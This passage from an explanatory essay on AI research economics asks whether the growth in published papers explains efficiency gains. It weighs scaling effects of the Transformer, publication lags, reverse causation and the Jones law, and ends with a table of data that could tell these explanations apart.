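The figures depend on extrapolating far beyond the experiments. Ho objects that an earlier version of the study extended its results to training runs about 100,000 times as large as its biggest experiments. That version also implied a total gain of more than 20,000-fold, compared with the later 3,360-fold, though at a somewhat larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues did not experiment with training data, which Ho suspects may be responsible for most software progress. The finding that a few design changes mattered far more than the others is more secure than the exact shares.

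### Explanations for a weak link

Few papers contribute much to gains in AI capability. One 2017 paper introduced the Transformer design, and tens of thousands of other AI papers appeared that year. The number of papers published in a year is almost no guide to whether any of them contains an idea that important.

Publishing more papers could make major breakthroughs more likely, but a decade of data could easily fail to show the link. Suppose a field produces two major breakthroughs in five years, then doubles its output of papers, which raises the expected number of breakthroughs to four in the next five years. There would still be a 24% chance of two or fewer breakthroughs in the second period.

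Because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with computing power, measured efficiency can rise as training runs grow, even without new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of ever-larger models with the same design would improve in efficiency by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary Transformers. An analyst who compared the 63% with a growing number of papers would credit the papers with gains that came from larger training runs.

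*Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* describes another Epoch AI analysis, which attributed only 5% to 40% of progress on two language tests to software. Papers can't have had much direct influence on the rest. The software share appeared to fall after the Transformer arrived, but Ho, the study's lead author, doubts this result is reliable.

Training compute can't explain all the gains in AI capability. Ho points out that capabilities improved during the year before February 2026 even though training compute hardly grew, and thinks better data is a more likely cause. Companies spend billions of dollars on data. This spending is also research effort, but much of it probably never leads to a paper.

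The gains from an idea can grow for years after its publication as training runs get larger. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency about 77-fold at the scale of 2017 training runs and 352-fold at the scale of 2023 runs. They warn that some innovations may look unimpressive in small experiments, so researchers may overlook them until someone tries them at a large scale.

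A constant delay doesn't affect the growth-ratio estimate, but it can make a useful input fail the λ = 0 test. If papers take five years to affect capability, a jump in publishing this year will appear to have no effect on this year's progress. But a long enough delay could explain almost any weak link. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments don't show how long the usual delay is, so this explanation remains largely untested.

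Papers often follow breakthroughs because researchers move into a field once it has started to produce results. Erdil and colleagues raise a similar problem for Stockfish, where people may run more tests when improvements seem within reach. They say this could make the estimated effect of testing too high or too low, and might even overturn their positive result.

Reverse causation can hide a real link between papers and progress, but it can also make a link look stronger than it is. A new method might make efficiency grow twice as fast for five years. If the number of papers doubled a year after the method's discovery but the additional papers contributed nothing, four of the five years of fast progress would also be years of heavy publishing, and an analyst would probably estimate a positive λ. If researchers instead crowded into a field whenever it got stuck, the estimate of λ would be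 too low. The more than fourfold growth of arXiv's AI category, which Brand reported, could be a cause of recent progress, a reaction to it or both.

Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an instrument, something that affects progress only by changing research input. Erdil and colleagues looked for one but found no convincing candidate with enough data.

Of the four explanations, computing power has the most direct experimental support. It also helps explain why a few ideas account for so much of the gain, since the Transformer contributed far more when developers trained larger models. The evidence for the other two mostly concerns what could happen rather than how much they have affected AI.

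### The case that progress needed more papers

When ideas are getting harder to find, the Jones law predicts steady progress alongside a growing number of papers. The important question is how fast AI would have improved if the number of papers had stopped growing.

The computer vision example shows how much the answer depends on λ. Efficiency started out growing at 0.924 a year, and with λ = 1 the growth rates imply β = 0.69. If the number of authors had stayed at its 2012 level, the Jones law would give

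A^β = 1 + β × 0.924 × t

where t is the number of years and A starts at 1. After ten years A^β is about 7.4, so A is about 18. Computer vision would have become 18 times as efficient, not 10,000 times. With λ and β both zero, efficiency would have risen 10,000-fold anyway. The two versions fit the actual record equally well, although they disagree by a factor of more than 500 about what the additional authors achieved.

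Many papers with modest results may also have made the large gains possible. Gundlach and colleagues note that some changes with little effect on efficiency make training more stable and reliable. Others save time and energy without reducing the number of calculations. Developers may have needed such improvements to train models large enough for the Transformer's advantage to matter.

The Stockfish result somewhat supports this view, since more testing went with faster progress, but it supports the importance of research effort more than that of papers. According to Stanford HAI, academic institutions wrote 68% of the 2024 AI papers with known author affiliations, while companies wrote 11%. Of the 95 notable models of 2025, companies produced 87 on their own and academic institutions only one. Company researchers use academic ideas, so these figures don't make academic papers irrelevant,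 but progress is unlikely to have depended equally on all the growth in publishing.

### Data that would separate the explanations

Each explanation makes a different prediction that researchers could check.

| Explanation | Data needed | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Few papers matter | A list of the published methods that developers use in leading systems | The number of new methods in use barely changes as the total number of papers grows |
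| Computing power drives the gains | Experiments with old and new methods at many scales, including large ones | Most of the gains disappear when computing power stays fixed |
| Results arrive with a delay | The dates when methods were published and when developers first used them at scale | Changes in publishing come before changes in progress by a regular interval |
| Papers follow breakthroughs | Monthly paper counts before and after major advances | Publishing surges after an advance, but the surge doesn't speed up later progress |
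| Progress needed more papers | Fields that lost research funding for unrelated reasons, such as a general budget cut | Progress slows after research falls |

Analysts could also run the λ = 0 test on AI if they had more frequent output data. In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up discovery. A similar record for machine learning, with a date and a measured efficiency gain for each discovery, would show the ups and downs that a ten-year average hides.

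Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code, so outside researchers often can't tell which published ideas those models use.
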